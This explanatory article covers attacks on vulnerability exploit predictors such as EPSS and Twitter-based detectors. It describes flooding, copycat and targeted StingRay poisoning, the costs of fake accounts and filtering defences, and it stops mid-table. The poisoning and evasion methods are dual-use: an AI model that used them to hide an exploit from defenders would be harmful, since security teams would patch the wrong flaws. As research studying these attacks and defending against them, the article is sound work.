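# Adversarial manipulation of the public signals that exploit predictors depend on

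## How exploit predictors use public signals, and which of them an attacker can change

An exploit predictor is a statistical model that estimates whether attackers have exploited, or will exploit, a known software vulnerability. Security teams use the estimate to decide which flaws to repair first. Many of the predictor's inputs are public signals, such as social media posts, code that researchers publish to prove that a flaw is real, and the text and links in vulnerability databases. Outsiders can change several of these signals, so someone who wants a dangerous flaw to look harmless, or a harmless one to look dangerous, can try to shift the prediction without altering the model. Few experiments on this have been published (two academic studies by one research group, a dissertation and one test by a security vendor), so most claims about how serious the problem is rest on simulation or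 inference.

Exploit predictors exist because organisations have far more vulnerabilities than they can fix. The CVE programme (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability a standard identifier, such as CVE-2014-0160 for the Heartbleed bug, and a record. Both the identifier and the record are called a CVE. MITRE, the non-profit organisation that keeps the list, published 25,068 CVEs in 2022 (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, 2023). FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, now expects about 66,000 in 2026 (Salivio, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, 2026). Companies don't keep up with repairs. Jacobs and colleagues cite research on hundreds of companies in which the median monthly repair rate was 15.5% of open vulnerabilities, and a quarter of the companies repaired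 less than 6.6%.

Attackers exploit only a small share of CVEs. From July 2016 to the end of 2022, the sensors that Jacobs and colleagues used recorded attacks against 12,243 of 192,035 CVEs, or 6.4%. Newer figures look similar. Empirical Security's *Empirical Foundation* reports more than 18,000 exploited CVEs in the company's own sensor data, and its *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports over 318,000 published CVEs to score, which gives roughly 6%. Both percentages are lower bounds, because sensors detect only the attacks they have been set up to recognise.

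A severity rating doesn't find that small share very well. Jacobs and colleagues compared the usual rating, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), with the third version of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a free service under FIRST that gives every CVE a daily probability of exploitation in the next 30 days. Patching everything that CVSS rates 7 or higher would have covered 82.1% of the CVEs under attack in December 2022, but would have meant handling 58.1% of all published CVEs. EPSS reached the same coverage with 7.3%. EPSS's developers made these measurements themselves, using their own partners' sensor data, but the gap is too wide for minor problems with the data to explain.

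### One vulnerability, from disclosure to score

A hypothetical flaw, V, in a file-transfer server lets a remote attacker run code. On day 0 the vendor publishes an advisory and a patch, and a CVE record appears with a short description, the product's name and a few links. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds a severity vector and a weakness class.

The CVE record matters because automated scoring starts from it. On 5 October 2026, Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 identifiers that were already public but had no CVE record, some of them with working exploits. Tools that read the CVE list miss all of them.

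V has its record, and by day 1 people are posting about it. On day 3 a researcher publishes a proof of concept (PoC) on GitHub. A PoC is code that demonstrates the flaw, whether or not anyone uses it in an attack. A few days later a scanning tool adds a check for V, and the record lists more links.

Each day, software turns these traces into a row of numbers, called features. V's row might hold 1 for "description mentions code execution", 6 for the number of references, 40 for posts in the last seven days and 1 for "exploit code on GitHub". Features differ between predictors, but some are typically crude. For its social-media input, the version of EPSS that Jacobs and colleagues describe counted original tweets naming the CVE over 7, 30 and 90 days, without checking their content or filtering out bots.

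EPSS and several related models then pass the row through gradient-boosted decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes/no tests (such as "more than 25 posts in the last 30 days?") that ends in a small number. The model adds up the numbers from many trees, and a calibration step converts the sum into a probability. Faking more posts can therefore change the score only when the count crosses a threshold in one of the trees. If a tree splits at 25, the 26th post can change its output but the next 500 won't, though another tree may split at a higher count.

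Suppose V scores 0.14, a 14% chance that sensors will see at least one attempted attack in the next 30 days. Empirical Security, which runs the infrastructure behind EPSS and sells a larger model of its own, says teams usually work through the top 10 or 15 percent of scores each cycle, sort scores into tiers with deadlines, or handle everything above a cutoff such as 0.10. With that cutoff, V gets patched unless an attacker brings its score below 0.10. With a fixed capacity, V's rank decides. If the team can make 400 repairs and V ranks 390th, an attacker could push V out of the queue by making 11 lower-ranked vulnerabilities look dangerous enough to rank above it, without changing any of V's own signals.

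Public signals matter more in EPSS because it uses exploitation telemetry, the sensor records of real attacks, only to train the model. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the daily scoring leaves these records out, partly because they come from commercial partners whose data a live score would reveal, and partly because a model given recent attack data would rate every CVE without recorded attacks very low. V's score on a given day therefore comes from signals such as its CVE record, exploit code and online discussion, even if sensors are already detecting attacks. FIRST does tell users that evidence of actual attacks should override the score. Empirical Security's commercial model includes past telemetry among its inputs, which should make its scores harder to change with posts alone, though nobody has published a test of that.

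### Precision, recall and the trouble with rare events

Imagine 10,000 published vulnerabilities, of which attackers exploit 500. A predictor flags 400, and 300 of those are among the exploited ones.

Precision is the share of flagged vulnerabilities that attackers exploit, and recall is the share of exploited vulnerabilities that the predictor flagged. Practitioners often call them efficiency and coverage. If a predictor flags 400 vulnerabilities, and attackers exploit 300 of those and 500 in total, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. A team can trade one for the other by moving the cut-off score for flagging. At a cut-off of 0.36, the third version of EPSS had a precision of 78.5% and a recall of 67.8%. When Jacobs and colleagues lowered the cut-off until EPSS flagged about 28,000 CVEs, recall rose to 90.4% and precision fell to 24.1%.

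The split between 500 and 9,500 is called class imbalance. It makes accuracy misleading, because a model that never flags anything is right 95% of the time here. It also means that a low false-alarm rate can still produce many false alarms relative to correct ones. In *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of Social Media*, Sabottke, Suciu and Dumitras built a detector of real-world exploits from Twitter posts, and 77 of the 5,865 vulnerabilities in their data (1.3%) were exploited. A 1% false-alarm rate there would produce about 58 false alarms, against at most 77 correct ones.

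An attacker can use the imbalance between harmless and exploited vulnerabilities. Suppose someone gets 100 harmless vulnerabilities flagged in the invented set of 10,000. That is about 1% of the harmless ones, but precision drops from 75% to 60% while recall stays the same. Hiding V barely changes the overall figures: recall falls from 60% to 59.8% and precision from 75% to 74.9%. A team that watches only those figures will notice the 100 decoys long before it notices the one hidden exploit.

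### Changing the inputs, or changing what the model learns

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters the inputs for one case at prediction time. For V, that would mean changing its features until the trees output 0.08 instead of 0.14. To raise a decoy's score, the attacker might post about a harmless flaw or publish a repository that claims to exploit it.

A poisoning attack manipulates the data from which the model learns. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) describes a variant that works roughly like this. The attacker has an exploit for a vulnerability, V, and expects people to use certain words when they start writing about it. He picks older vulnerabilities that resemble V, have no known exploit and have drawn few tweets, and posts about them using those words. When the owner next trains the model, the words appear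 repeatedly alongside vulnerabilities that nobody exploited, so the model gives them less weight as signs of exploitation. When people later describe V honestly, the model fails to flag it. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with any labels, because the older vulnerabilities are correctly labelled "not exploited".

That method requires a model that uses the words in posts. Against a model that only counts posts, the equivalent would be to inflate the counts for unexploited CVEs until a high count is only a weak sign of exploitation. This is an inference from how the features work.

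Poisoning and evasion are about where the manipulation enters. Attacks also differ in aim. An availability attack degrades the predictor in general, for instance by spraying posts with random CVE numbers and security jargon until the social-media features turn to noise. A targeted attack changes the outcome for V and tries to leave everything else intact, so that the owner keeps trusting the model. Either aim can go with either route, although evasion, which handles one case at a time, is a laborious way to wreck a whole model. (Sabottke and colleagues use older terms: "exploratory" for attacks on the data at prediction time, and "causative" for attacks that reach the training data as well.)

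Poisoning only works if fresh public data enters training, as it does with exploit predictors. Attackers change their habits and new products appear, so a model becomes less accurate unless it is retrained. FIRST expects to rebuild EPSS at least twice a year, refreshing all of the underlying data each time. The final model in the 2023 paper was trained on data from the twelve months up to 31 October 2022. Anything outsiders posted about a CVE in those months could have entered the training set, paired with whatever happened to that CVE afterwards.

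Some safeguards limit manipulation. People on the EPSS data team add new sources and update the model by hand, although daily collection is automated. Empirical Security monitors its commercial feeds for changes in volume and shifts in the distribution of inputs, which should catch a crude flood of fake activity but may not catch a modest number of posts about obscure, unexploited CVEs. The company also keeps a strict record of the data its system had on each past day. This is sound practice for evaluation, but it means that a burst of fake posts stays in the record after the platform has deleted the accounts, unless someone recognises and removes it.

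### What the attacker knows and what the attacker can write

Suciu and colleagues argue that studies of attacks on machine learning tend to assume an adversary who knows or controls too much. They propose the FAIL model, a checklist named for its four dimensions.

Features are the inputs the attacker knows about. Algorithm is how much the attacker knows about the learning method, from nothing to the exact parameters. Instances are the training examples the attacker can obtain. Leverage is the set of features the attacker can modify. An attacker who lacks some of this knowledge has to build a substitute model, practise on it, and hope that what fools the substitute also fools the original.

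EPSS gives a mixed result on this checklist. Its developers published the feature families and learning method of the third version, and anyone can collect the posts, repositories and CVE records behind the features. The telemetry that supplies the labels is closed, as are the trained model and its code. An author at CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, calls the process opaque despite sitting on the EPSS working group at FIRST. However, EPSS publishes free daily scores for every CVE, so an attacker could plant a signal and look up the result the next day. People who attack a proprietary malware detector would value that kind of feedback. The EPSS feedback would be noisy, since other people's posts and code also move the score.

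Leverage is where most of the argument lies. It is easiest to see in a linear model, such as the one Sabottke and colleagues used, where the score is a weighted sum. If *W* is the set of features that the attacker can write to, then

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{i \in W} w_i x_i + \sum_{i \notin W} w_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$, $w_i$ its weight and $b$ a constant. Evasion can change only the first sum. If the features outside *W* already put V far above the line, no amount of posting brings it down. Poisoning gets at the weights themselves, including, indirectly, those of features that the attacker cannot write to.

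Jacobs and colleagues acknowledged that malicious actors might manipulate the data EPSS takes from GitHub or Twitter. They had no evidence that anyone had done so, and they expected the large number of separate sources to limit an attacker's influence. That is reasonable, but the number of sources is a poor guide to how much each one affects the scores. Of the 1,477 features in their model, 1,096 were vendor names and three recorded published exploit code, yet those three together contributed more to the scores than any other family of features. One of the three recorded exploit code on GitHub, where anyone can open a repository.

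The table sets out who can write to what. "Outsider" means someone with no special access to the platform, database or sensor.

| Signal | Who writes it | What an outsider can do | Presence or content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media posts | Any account holder | Add freely; alter or delete only their own | EPSS v3 counted mentions; the detector of Sabottke and colleagues also used the words |
| Account statistics (followers, age, verification) | The platform, from users' behaviour | Raise follower counts; take over or buy an established account | Numerical values; no reading |
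| Code repositories | Anyone on GitHub; maintainers decide what enters Metasploit, a penetration-testing toolkit | Add freely on GitHub; alter or delete only their own | A yes/no flag in EPSS v3; a classifier now sorts the code first |
| Advisory text and references | Vendors, CVE record authors, NVD staff | Publish pages that a record may later cite; Suciu and colleagues assume no direct edits | Key phrases from the description; number and type of links |
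| Exploitation telemetry | Sensors that security companies operate | Add, by sending attack traffic to a sensor; no altering or deleting | Whether traffic matched a known attack pattern that day |

Several entries in this table are less certain than they look. Sabottke and colleagues assumed that even a rich attacker could not fake an account's creation date or its verification. Twitter, now X, has since started selling verification, and an attacker who hijacks an account also gets its real creation date. Suciu and colleagues likewise assumed, but did not test, that attackers could not alter the databases.

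Attackers may be able to influence telemetry even though it comes from privately controlled equipment. F5 Labs, for example, supplies EPSS with data on scanning and attempted attacks that its own sensors detect across the internet. Jacobs and colleagues count any recorded attempt as exploitation, successful or not, and say they cannot separate researchers' traffic from criminals', though they believe the researchers' share is small. Anyone able to send a recognisable attack to the right sensor could therefore in principle create evidence of exploitation. Because telemetry supplies the training labels, that evidence would be more useful to an attacker than a large number of tweets.

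Some academic predictors are easier to manipulate, through the labels they are trained on. *A Survey on Data-driven Software Vulnerability Assessment and Prioritization* (Le, Chen and Babar, 2021) lists eighteen entries in its table of exploit-likelihood studies. Thirteen draw on Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploit code, and five on Twitter. Where a study takes the archive as proof that an exploit exists, a contributor who gets a bogus entry accepted changes the label the predictor learns from.

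The last column of the table is changing because some predictors now read text. A model that only counts posts can't distinguish an empty claim from an honest one. A model that reads them can, but its output then also depends on how they are worded. Tenable's *VPR enhancements FAQ* describes a commercial score that draws on GitHub and Mastodon and uses generative AI to process selected web articles, tagging CVEs as, for example, exploited in the wild. A persuasive false article could get a CVE tagged this way if it were selected, which no number of contentless posts would do.

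Attackers can manipulate these signals by faking, flooding or suppressing them. Faking means planting a signal that misstates the facts, such as a repository with no working exploit in it. Flooding means posting so much that the counts are distorted or honest posts are drowned out, even if each post is unremarkable. Suppression makes an exploited vulnerability look less dangerous. It is much the hardest of the three for outsiders, who can add to almost every signal in the table but delete from almost none. Sabottke and colleagues assume that attackers cannot stop their victims from tweeting. An attacker can keep his own exploit code private, which takes no effort and leaves no trace. Otherwise he has to add signals, either to dilute what others publish about V or to poison the next round of training so that their warnings carry less weight.

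## The 2015 experiment: flooding a Twitter-based detector with fake tweets

In 2015 Sabottke and colleagues measured how much an attacker could damage an exploit detector only by adding tweets. They built the detector from a year of real Twitter data, then simulated the attack by mixing fake tweets into that data and training and testing the detector again. They looked up the price of fake accounts but posted no fake tweets on Twitter.

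### The detector

Between February 2014 and January 2015 the group collected 1.1 billion tweets, of which 287,717 named a specific CVE. They dropped vulnerabilities published before the collection began, which left 5,865. About 32,000 accounts posted about vulnerabilities. Heartbleed drew more than 25,000 tweets, while the median vulnerability drew 14.

To decide which vulnerabilities attackers had exploited in the wild, the researchers searched the descriptions of Symantec's antivirus and intrusion-prevention signatures, the patterns its products use to recognise known attacks. They counted the 77 vulnerabilities named in these descriptions as exploited. These labels are incomplete. Symantec had no security product for Linux, so the researchers counted CVE-2014-3153, a Linux flaw that attackers were known to use, as unexploited. De Sousa, de Faria and Miani found in *Evaluating the Performance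 of Twitter-based Exploit Detectors* (2020) that Symantec's descriptions omitted at least 248 of 1,338 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited between 2015 and 2018. Some of the "false alarms" in the 2015 results were therefore probably correct.

The detector described each vulnerability with 67 features. Of these, 31 recorded words in the tweets about it, such as "exploit", "beware" and "patch", and 12 described the tweets and accounts, such as the number of retweets or the average age of the accounts. Another 7 came from the CVSS severity rating and 17 from vulnerability databases. The researchers started from 1,000 candidate words, kept those most informative about exploitation, and removed by hand words that belonged to a single famous bug. Anyone who could tweet had some influence over the first two groups, 43 of the 67 features.

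A linear support vector machine (SVM) turned each row into a yes-or-no answer. It treats every vulnerability as a point in a space with 67 dimensions and looks for the flat boundary that separates the exploited points from the others with the widest possible gap. Real data seldom allow a clean split, so training balances the width of the gap against the errors:

$$\min_{w,\,b,\,\xi}\ \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\ge 1-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge 0$$

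Here $x_i$ is the row for vulnerability $i$, and $y_i$ is +1 if attackers exploited it and −1 if not. The vector $w$ holds the feature weights and $b$ is a constant. The first term penalises large weights because smaller weights widen the gap between the two classes. Each $\xi_i$ measures how far vulnerability $i$ falls on the wrong side of its class's edge of the gap, and $C$ sets the penalty for such errors. The detector computes $w\cdot x+b$ for a new vulnerability and labels it "exploited" if the result is positive. By varying $C$, the researchers could trade recall for precision, and they favoured precision.

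### Performance without an attacker

A detector that used only the CVSS score never reached 9% precision at any cut-off, so it raised at least ten false alarms for each correct one. The Twitter-based detector did much better. To test whether it could also detect exploits early, the researchers fed it the year's tweets one at a time, in order, and noted when its answer changed to "exploited". At a setting with 45% precision, this happened a median of two days before the first Symantec signature. It detected Heartbleed three hours after the first tweet. In about 20% of cases the first tweet came after the signature, so no tuning could have made the detector early.

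These results depend on few cases, because the group usually trained on a random half of the data and tested on the other half, which leaves about 38 exploited vulnerabilities in each. A random split also lets a detector learn from vulnerabilities published after the ones it classifies. The researchers acknowledged this and said that a year of data was too little to split by date.

Precision is also hard to interpret without recall. When de Sousa and colleagues trained a plain SVM on the same 2014 data, it found roughly 59 of the 77 exploited vulnerabilities (77%), but it flagged some 930 in total, so its precision was only 6%. A newer method that combines many decision trees reached 52% precision but found only 22% of the exploited vulnerabilities. The 2015 detector faced the same trade-off, but the paper doesn't give its recall at the 45% setting.

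### Three simulated adversaries

The researchers assumed that secrecy would not protect the detector. The tweets and Symantec descriptions were public, so a capable attacker could repeat the analysis to find which features mattered. The researchers simulated three attackers with different knowledge and resources. All three carried out availability attacks, adding tweets to both the training data and the test data.

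| Adversary | Knows | Controls | What it does | Precision under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blabbering | Nothing about the features or labels | The text and number of its own tweets | Tweets random CVE numbers with random security words | Stays above 50%, even after 1 million tweets |
| Word copycat | The features and the labels | Words and tweet counts, but not account statistics | Makes tweets about exploited and unexploited vulnerabilities use the same words | Falls towards 30% |
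| Full copycat | The features and the labels | Also followers, friends and posting histories; not creation dates or verification | Makes the accounts look alike as well as the words | About 20% after 300,000 tweets |

The copycats work in pairs. They pick an exploited and an unexploited vulnerability at random and tweet about them until the wording no longer distinguishes one from the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that "beware" appears in tweets about 40% of exploited vulnerabilities and 2% of the rest. Since attackers exploited 1.3% of all vulnerabilities in the data, the chance that a vulnerability with "beware" in its tweets is an exploited one is

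$$\frac{0.40\times 0.013}{0.40\times 0.013+0.02\times 0.987}\approx 0.21$$

The copycat cannot delete "beware" from honest tweets, but it can add the word to tweets about harmless vulnerabilities until 40% of them have it too. The chance that a vulnerability with the word is exploited then drops to 1.3%, the same as for a vulnerability picked at random. Retraining the SVM on such data pushes the weight of the now useless word towards zero, because training penalises large weights.

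### What the fake tweets did

At 50% precision, the detector raises one false alarm for every correct one. At 30% it raises more than two, and at 20% it raises four. In *Predicting Vulnerability Exploits With Twitter Analytics*, Dumitraș calls the damage from the first two adversaries limited. That is fair for the blabbering adversary but seems generous for the word copycat, since at 30% precision a security team would spend more than two thirds of its effort on false alarms.

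The paper reports precision under attack but not recall, so readers can't tell how many of the 77 exploited vulnerabilities the flooded detector still found. Precision can drop because harmless vulnerabilities start to trigger alarms or because exploited ones stop doing so, and the difference matters a great deal to a defender.

The amount of fake traffic is also large. The full copycat posts 300,000 tweets, more than the 287,717 real ones the researchers collected in the whole year. A detector's owner would notice from the total alone that the conversation had doubled. The study shows how such a flood would affect the detector's training, but it doesn't simulate an owner who notices the traffic and reacts.

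Even under the full copycat attack, precision stayed above the level of CVSS alone. Sabottke and colleagues attribute this to the features that did not come from Twitter. Of the 67 features in the SVM's weighted sum, the attacker can influence the 43 from Twitter but not the 24 from CVSS and the databases. After a successful copycat attack and retraining, the Twitter features no longer separate exploited vulnerabilities from the rest. The other features still do, about as well as they would have without any tweets, so they set a lower limit on precision.

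However, the floor depends on retraining. If the fake tweets arrive just after the owner has trained the model, the old weights still apply, and the Twitter part of the score can mislead the detector rather than merely adding no useful information. A harmless vulnerability with enough alarming tweets would then score high whatever its database entry contains. This is an inference from the way the score adds up. The simulation did not test it, because its fake tweets always reached the training data too.

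### What it would cost

When Sabottke and colleagues checked one seller on 16 February 2015, it had about 15,000 Twitter accounts in stock at $17 per thousand, or $255 for all of them. The researchers assumed each account would post only 20 to 50 tweets about CVEs, to stay below the volume at which a simple blacklist might catch it. Together the accounts could then post 300,000 to 750,000 tweets, at less than a tenth of a cent each.

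The $255 pays for the word copycat attack at best, which is weaker than the attack that cut precision to 20%. Accounts sold in bulk have few friends and followers, and the paper points out that a filter on user profiles could easily remove them. The full copycat attack needs accounts with plausible followers and posting histories, and the paper doesn't estimate their price.

Limiting each fake account to 20 to 50 tweets would also hide the accounts less well than it seems. Fewer than 1,000 of the 32,000 real accounts sent more than 20 tweets about CVEs in the year. If 15,000 fake accounts did so, they would outnumber equally active real accounts by about fifteen to one.

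Prices have gone up since. The Maryland group checked the same kind of offer again and found 1,000 accounts for $160 in both November 2019 and August 2021. At that rate 15,000 accounts would cost $2,400, although the seller had only 8,800 in stock on the first date and 11,800 on the second.

A more recent figure comes from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, which introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index in December 2025. Most platforms send a code to a new user's phone number, which the user must then enter. Vendors with large banks of SIM cards receive these codes for customers, and the index tracks their prices on more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, a verification for X cost $0.10 on average, so 15,000 would cost $1,500. *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, the paper in *Science* behind the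 index, describes this market as a cornerstone of online manipulation that nobody had studied systematically. Jon Roozenbeek, a co-author, called the costs "absolutely trivial", according to The Jerusalem Post.

The 2015 price was for finished accounts, while the 2025 price covers only the phone check, after which someone still has to create the account and run it. In the Cambridge researchers' own tests with US Facebook accounts, one large provider's verifications worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. The rates differed largely because platforms have learned to block virtual phone numbers. If X were as strict as Facebook and the buyer paid for failures, the cheaper kind of verification would cost nearly five times its list price per working account.

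Fake engagement is also for sale, and it is closer to what the full copycat needs. The University of Cambridge cites a 2022 study in which ten euros bought about 200 fake comments on a typical post. At that rate, 300,000 comments would cost €15,000. The comparison is crude, because commenting on a post is easier than writing plausible tweets about thousands of vulnerabilities, and neither price includes an established account. But a criminal group that expects to earn money from an exploit could afford even this much higher amount.

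### The attack on a larger data set

A doctoral dissertation from the same Maryland group repeated the experiment in 2021 with 1.4 million tweets about 52,551 vulnerabilities, collected over five years. The labels came from six sources of evidence and marked 1,873 vulnerabilities (3.6%) as exploited. The detector was again a linear SVM, but it used every word that was common enough in the training data, between 1,000 and 1,300 words, instead of 31 chosen ones. It was also trained only on vulnerabilities older than those it had to classify, as a real service would be.

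The dissertation measures performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of vulnerabilities that were exploited, which was 0.036 in the full data.

The blabbering adversary did far more harm this time. Only 10,000 random tweets, less than 1% of the number of real ones, lowered the score from 0.35 to 0.20. The effect levelled off after about 300,000 tweets. The copycat made the Twitter features useless, leaving the detector no better than the baselines that didn't use them.

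The dissertation attributes the damage to how the detector recorded words. For each vulnerability and each word, it stored a 1 if any tweet about the vulnerability contained the word, and a 0 otherwise. A single fake tweet can therefore change a 0 to a 1. In the invented example above, raising "beware" from 2% to 40% of about 5,800 harmless vulnerabilities would take about 2,200 tweets. The longer word list probably made things worse, because random security words match useful features more often when the list has a thousand words. A representation that accounted for how often a word appears would make the attacker send more tweets, but it would not stop him.

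These results are hard to compare directly with those of 2015 because both the data and the measures differ. But they show that the resistance to random noise in 2015 was a property of that detector. They also change the cost of an attack. The dissertation assumed 10 to 20 tweets per account, so 1,000 accounts could send the 10,000 tweets, and those accounts would cost $160 at the 2021 price.

The accounts an attacker needs depend on the features the detector uses. In the 2014 data, de Sousa and colleagues found that statistics about tweets and users usually helped more than the words did, which fits the extra damage the full copycat did in 2015. The dissertation found the opposite on its larger data set: word features alone scored 0.39, while features about the accounts and their activity scored only 0.12. An attacker can fool a detector that relies mostly on words with new accounts that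 have few followers, since account age and follower count have little effect on its predictions.

An attack that halves a detector's performance is also easy to notice if the owner regularly tests the detector on vulnerabilities with known outcomes. The dissertation makes this point, which is one reason the group also studied targeted poisoning.

### Trusting only the informative accounts

As their main defence, Sabottke and colleagues propose ignoring most Twitter accounts. They ranked accounts by the harmonic mean of $p$, the share of an account's CVE tweets that concerned exploited vulnerabilities, and $r$, the share of all exploited vulnerabilities that the account had mentioned. This mean, $2pr/(p+r)$, is high only if both shares are reasonably high.

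Three invented accounts show the effect. A news bot that tweets once about each of 5,000 vulnerabilities, including 75 of the 77 exploited ones, has $p=0.015$ and $r=0.97$, and scores 0.03. Someone who tweets only about Heartbleed has $p=1$ but $r=0.013$, and also scores about 0.03. A repairman who posts about ten vulnerabilities, five of them exploited, scores 0.11. In the real data, the top accounts included computer repairmen, security researchers and enthusiasts.

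The researchers kept the top 20% of accounts and found that the detector trained on their tweets alone was about as precise as before. They wrote that this "fortifies the classifier against low tier adversarial threats", but they measured precision on clean data, and their published attack results are all for the unfiltered detector. The dissertation's attack results are also all for the unfiltered detector. Its filter kept the most informative 10%, or 13,906 accounts, and the detector scored 0.32 with their tweets and 0.31 with everyone's, again without fake tweets in the data. These experiments show that filtering barely affects accuracy, but its protection against fake tweets is argued rather than measured.

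This is a decent argument against the attacks described so far. An account bought last week has no record of tweeting about exploited vulnerabilities, so it isn't on the list and its tweets don't count. To get on the list, an attacker would have to post accurate, timely warnings about real exploits, and the dissertation points out that this would help the detector in the meantime.

But the list makes a small number of accounts more valuable to hijack, a risk noted in both studies. Someone who hijacked a few dozen of the 4,335 accounts on the 2015 list would have more influence on the filtered detector than on the unfiltered one. An attacker could also spend a year building up good accounts and then misuse them. The filter probably also excludes some of the best evidence. Sabottke and colleagues stress the value of victims who report attacks, but a victim who tweets only about one incident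 gets a low rank.

The 2015 test may also not have been entirely fair. Ranking the accounts requires knowing which vulnerabilities attackers exploited, and the paper doesn't say whether the researchers ranked accounts on one period and tested the detector on a later one. If they used the whole year for both, the ranking already contained some information about which vulnerabilities the detector was supposed to identify.

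### Adding posts without removing any

Sabottke and colleagues attribute their detector's security to the fact that an attacker can add messages to the Twitter stream but cannot remove other people's. This is true of the messages, but less true of the features that a detector computes from them.

Fake tweets can't lower a count, as the researchers assume. If ten verified accounts have tweeted about a vulnerability, no number of fake tweets makes that nine. But fake tweets can lower an average. Suppose ten honest accounts, each five years old, have tweeted about a vulnerability, and an attacker adds tweets from 40 accounts that are a month old. The average account age drops from 60 months to about 13, even though the honest tweets are all still there. The 2015 detector used several such averages, including account age, which the researchers listed among the things that even the full copycat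 could not fake. He can't backdate an account, but he can lower the average by tweeting from new ones.

The assumption also depends on when the owner collects the tweets. The 2015 study recorded tweets as people posted them, so later deletions did not affect its data. De Sousa and colleagues collected their tweets for 2015 to 2018 afterwards, with a search tool that could not find deleted tweets or tweets from deleted accounts. They got 44,570 tweets in four years, about 11,000 a year, whereas the Maryland group's two collections each averaged around 280,000 a year. De Sousa and colleagues suspect that deletions caused the difference. Deletions can hardly explain all of such a large gap, and the team also discarded tweets about vulnerabilities from earlier years. Still, a detector trained on tweets gathered by later searches can miss honest posts. An attacker could exploit this by getting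 honest accounts suspended, for instance through false complaints, so that their warnings are missing from the next round of training. None of these studies tested that attack or found evidence of it.

The platform can also remove posts from a detector's view. In 2015, Twitter's free stream delivered every tweet that matched a keyword if the matches stayed below 1% of all traffic, and only a sample if they exceeded it. A big enough flood of fake tweets would have crowded out honest ones, but 750,000 in a year would not have come near the limit, since the researchers had collected 1.1 billion tweets in total.

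Access has become much more expensive since X announced in February 2023 that it would charge for what had mostly been free. NetLab UFRJ's *X/Twitter*, an assessment by a research laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, lists a plan at $5,000 a month for up to a million posts, and adds that X introduced pay-per-use pricing in 2026. On that plan, 750,000 fake tweets in one month would use up three quarters of the quota of the detector's owner. If the quota ran out, the owner would miss later posts from honest users. With pay-per-use, the owner would pay for the attacker's tweets. This follows from the pricing, but no published experiment has tested this.

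### Whether Twitter helped in the first place

Bullough, Yanchenko and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-source Data*, questioned whether such detectors are useful even when nobody is manipulating the tweets. Sabottke and colleagues had shown that tweets improved on CVSS scores and database fields, but had not compared the tweets' text with the description in each vulnerability's database entry. Bullough and colleagues did so for 2,712 vulnerabilities that people tweeted about in the first five months of 2016. The tweets did no better than the descriptions, which are free and available immediately.

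They also showed how much the choice of test data can inflate a model's measured performance. With database features and a random split, their SVM had 74% precision and 65% recall. When they trained it on older vulnerabilities and tested it on newer ones, precision fell to 47% and recall to 34%. When they also left out vulnerabilities for which exploit code was already public at disclosure, precision fell to 17% and recall to under 3%. They concluded that models built on database entries and social media alone were unlikely to be useful in practice.

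This conclusion is weaker for detectors of real attacks, because Bullough and colleagues counted a vulnerability as exploited if the public archive Exploit-DB held code for it. They were therefore predicting whether someone would publish a proof of concept. The 2021 dissertation also trained only on past data but used evidence of attacks as its labels, and found that words from tweets scored 0.39 against 0.11 for the database features. Later work partly supports the critics' point about time. When de Sousa and colleagues trained on earlier years and tested on 2018, the harmonic mean of precision and recall dropped from 0.62 to about 0.2, although they doubt that ageing data was the cause.

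The disagreement matters because once the model has retrained on the fake tweets, flooding can remove only the benefit that Twitter had added. If tweets add nothing to the database descriptions, as Bullough and colleagues found for published exploit code, the owner can drop them and the attacker has wasted his $300. If they add as much as the dissertation found for real attacks, the owner has a good reason to keep using them, and flooding the detector is worthwhile for the attacker.

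## The StingRay experiments: teaching a predictor to overlook one exploit

An attacker who holds a single new exploit wants the predictor to miss that one vulnerability, so that potential victims get no early warning, but to stay accurate otherwise. Flooding doesn't suit this attacker because it visibly damages the predictor. Suciu and colleagues designed the StingRay attack for this purpose. In 2018 they simulated it against four machine-learning systems, including a rebuilt version of the 2015 Twitter-based detector, and it hid the chosen vulnerability in 6% of attempts. *Data-Driven Techniques for Vulnerability Assessments* (Suciu, 2021), the doctoral dissertation that repeated the flooding attack, also repeated StingRay, and the best-equipped attacker succeeded in 56% of attempts.

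### Why the attacker tweets about other vulnerabilities

An outsider who wants an exploit predictor to miss V has to tweet about older, unexploited vulnerabilities that are already in the training data, using the words people will use about V, so that those words count for less after retraining. The simplest poisoning method, adding V to the training data with the label "not exploited", isn't available to outsiders because the rows come from vulnerability databases and the labels depend on whether an exploit exists.

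The fixed labels also help the attacker. To poison an Android malware detector, one of the other three systems, the researchers made harmless apps resemble a malicious one, which risked getting them labeled malicious. They submitted the altered apps to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. Of the 11,847 made from harmless originals, 1,311 (11%) came back as malware, which made them useless as poison. By contrast, an old vulnerability stays labeled "not exploited" however alarming the fake tweets about it are, so the attacker can copy as much of V's Twitter profile onto it as he likes.

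### A worked example with three features

Suppose a toy predictor has learned from 60 exploited and 960 unexploited vulnerabilities (all the numbers in this example are invented). It checks whether tweets about a vulnerability contain the word "webshell", whether they contain "transfer", and whether the database entry mentions remote code execution. Each feature is worth a number of points that depends on how much more common it is among exploited vulnerabilities:

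$$w_i=\log_2\frac{\text{share of exploited vulnerabilities with feature } i}{\text{share of unexploited vulnerabilities with feature } i}$$

The predictor adds up the points for the features a vulnerability has, subtracts 4 because unexploited vulnerabilities outnumber exploited ones by 16 to 1, and flags the vulnerability if the result is above zero. For simplicity, it ignores missing features.

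| Feature | Exploited, with feature | Unexploited, with feature | Points | Unexploited, after poisoning | Points after poisoning |
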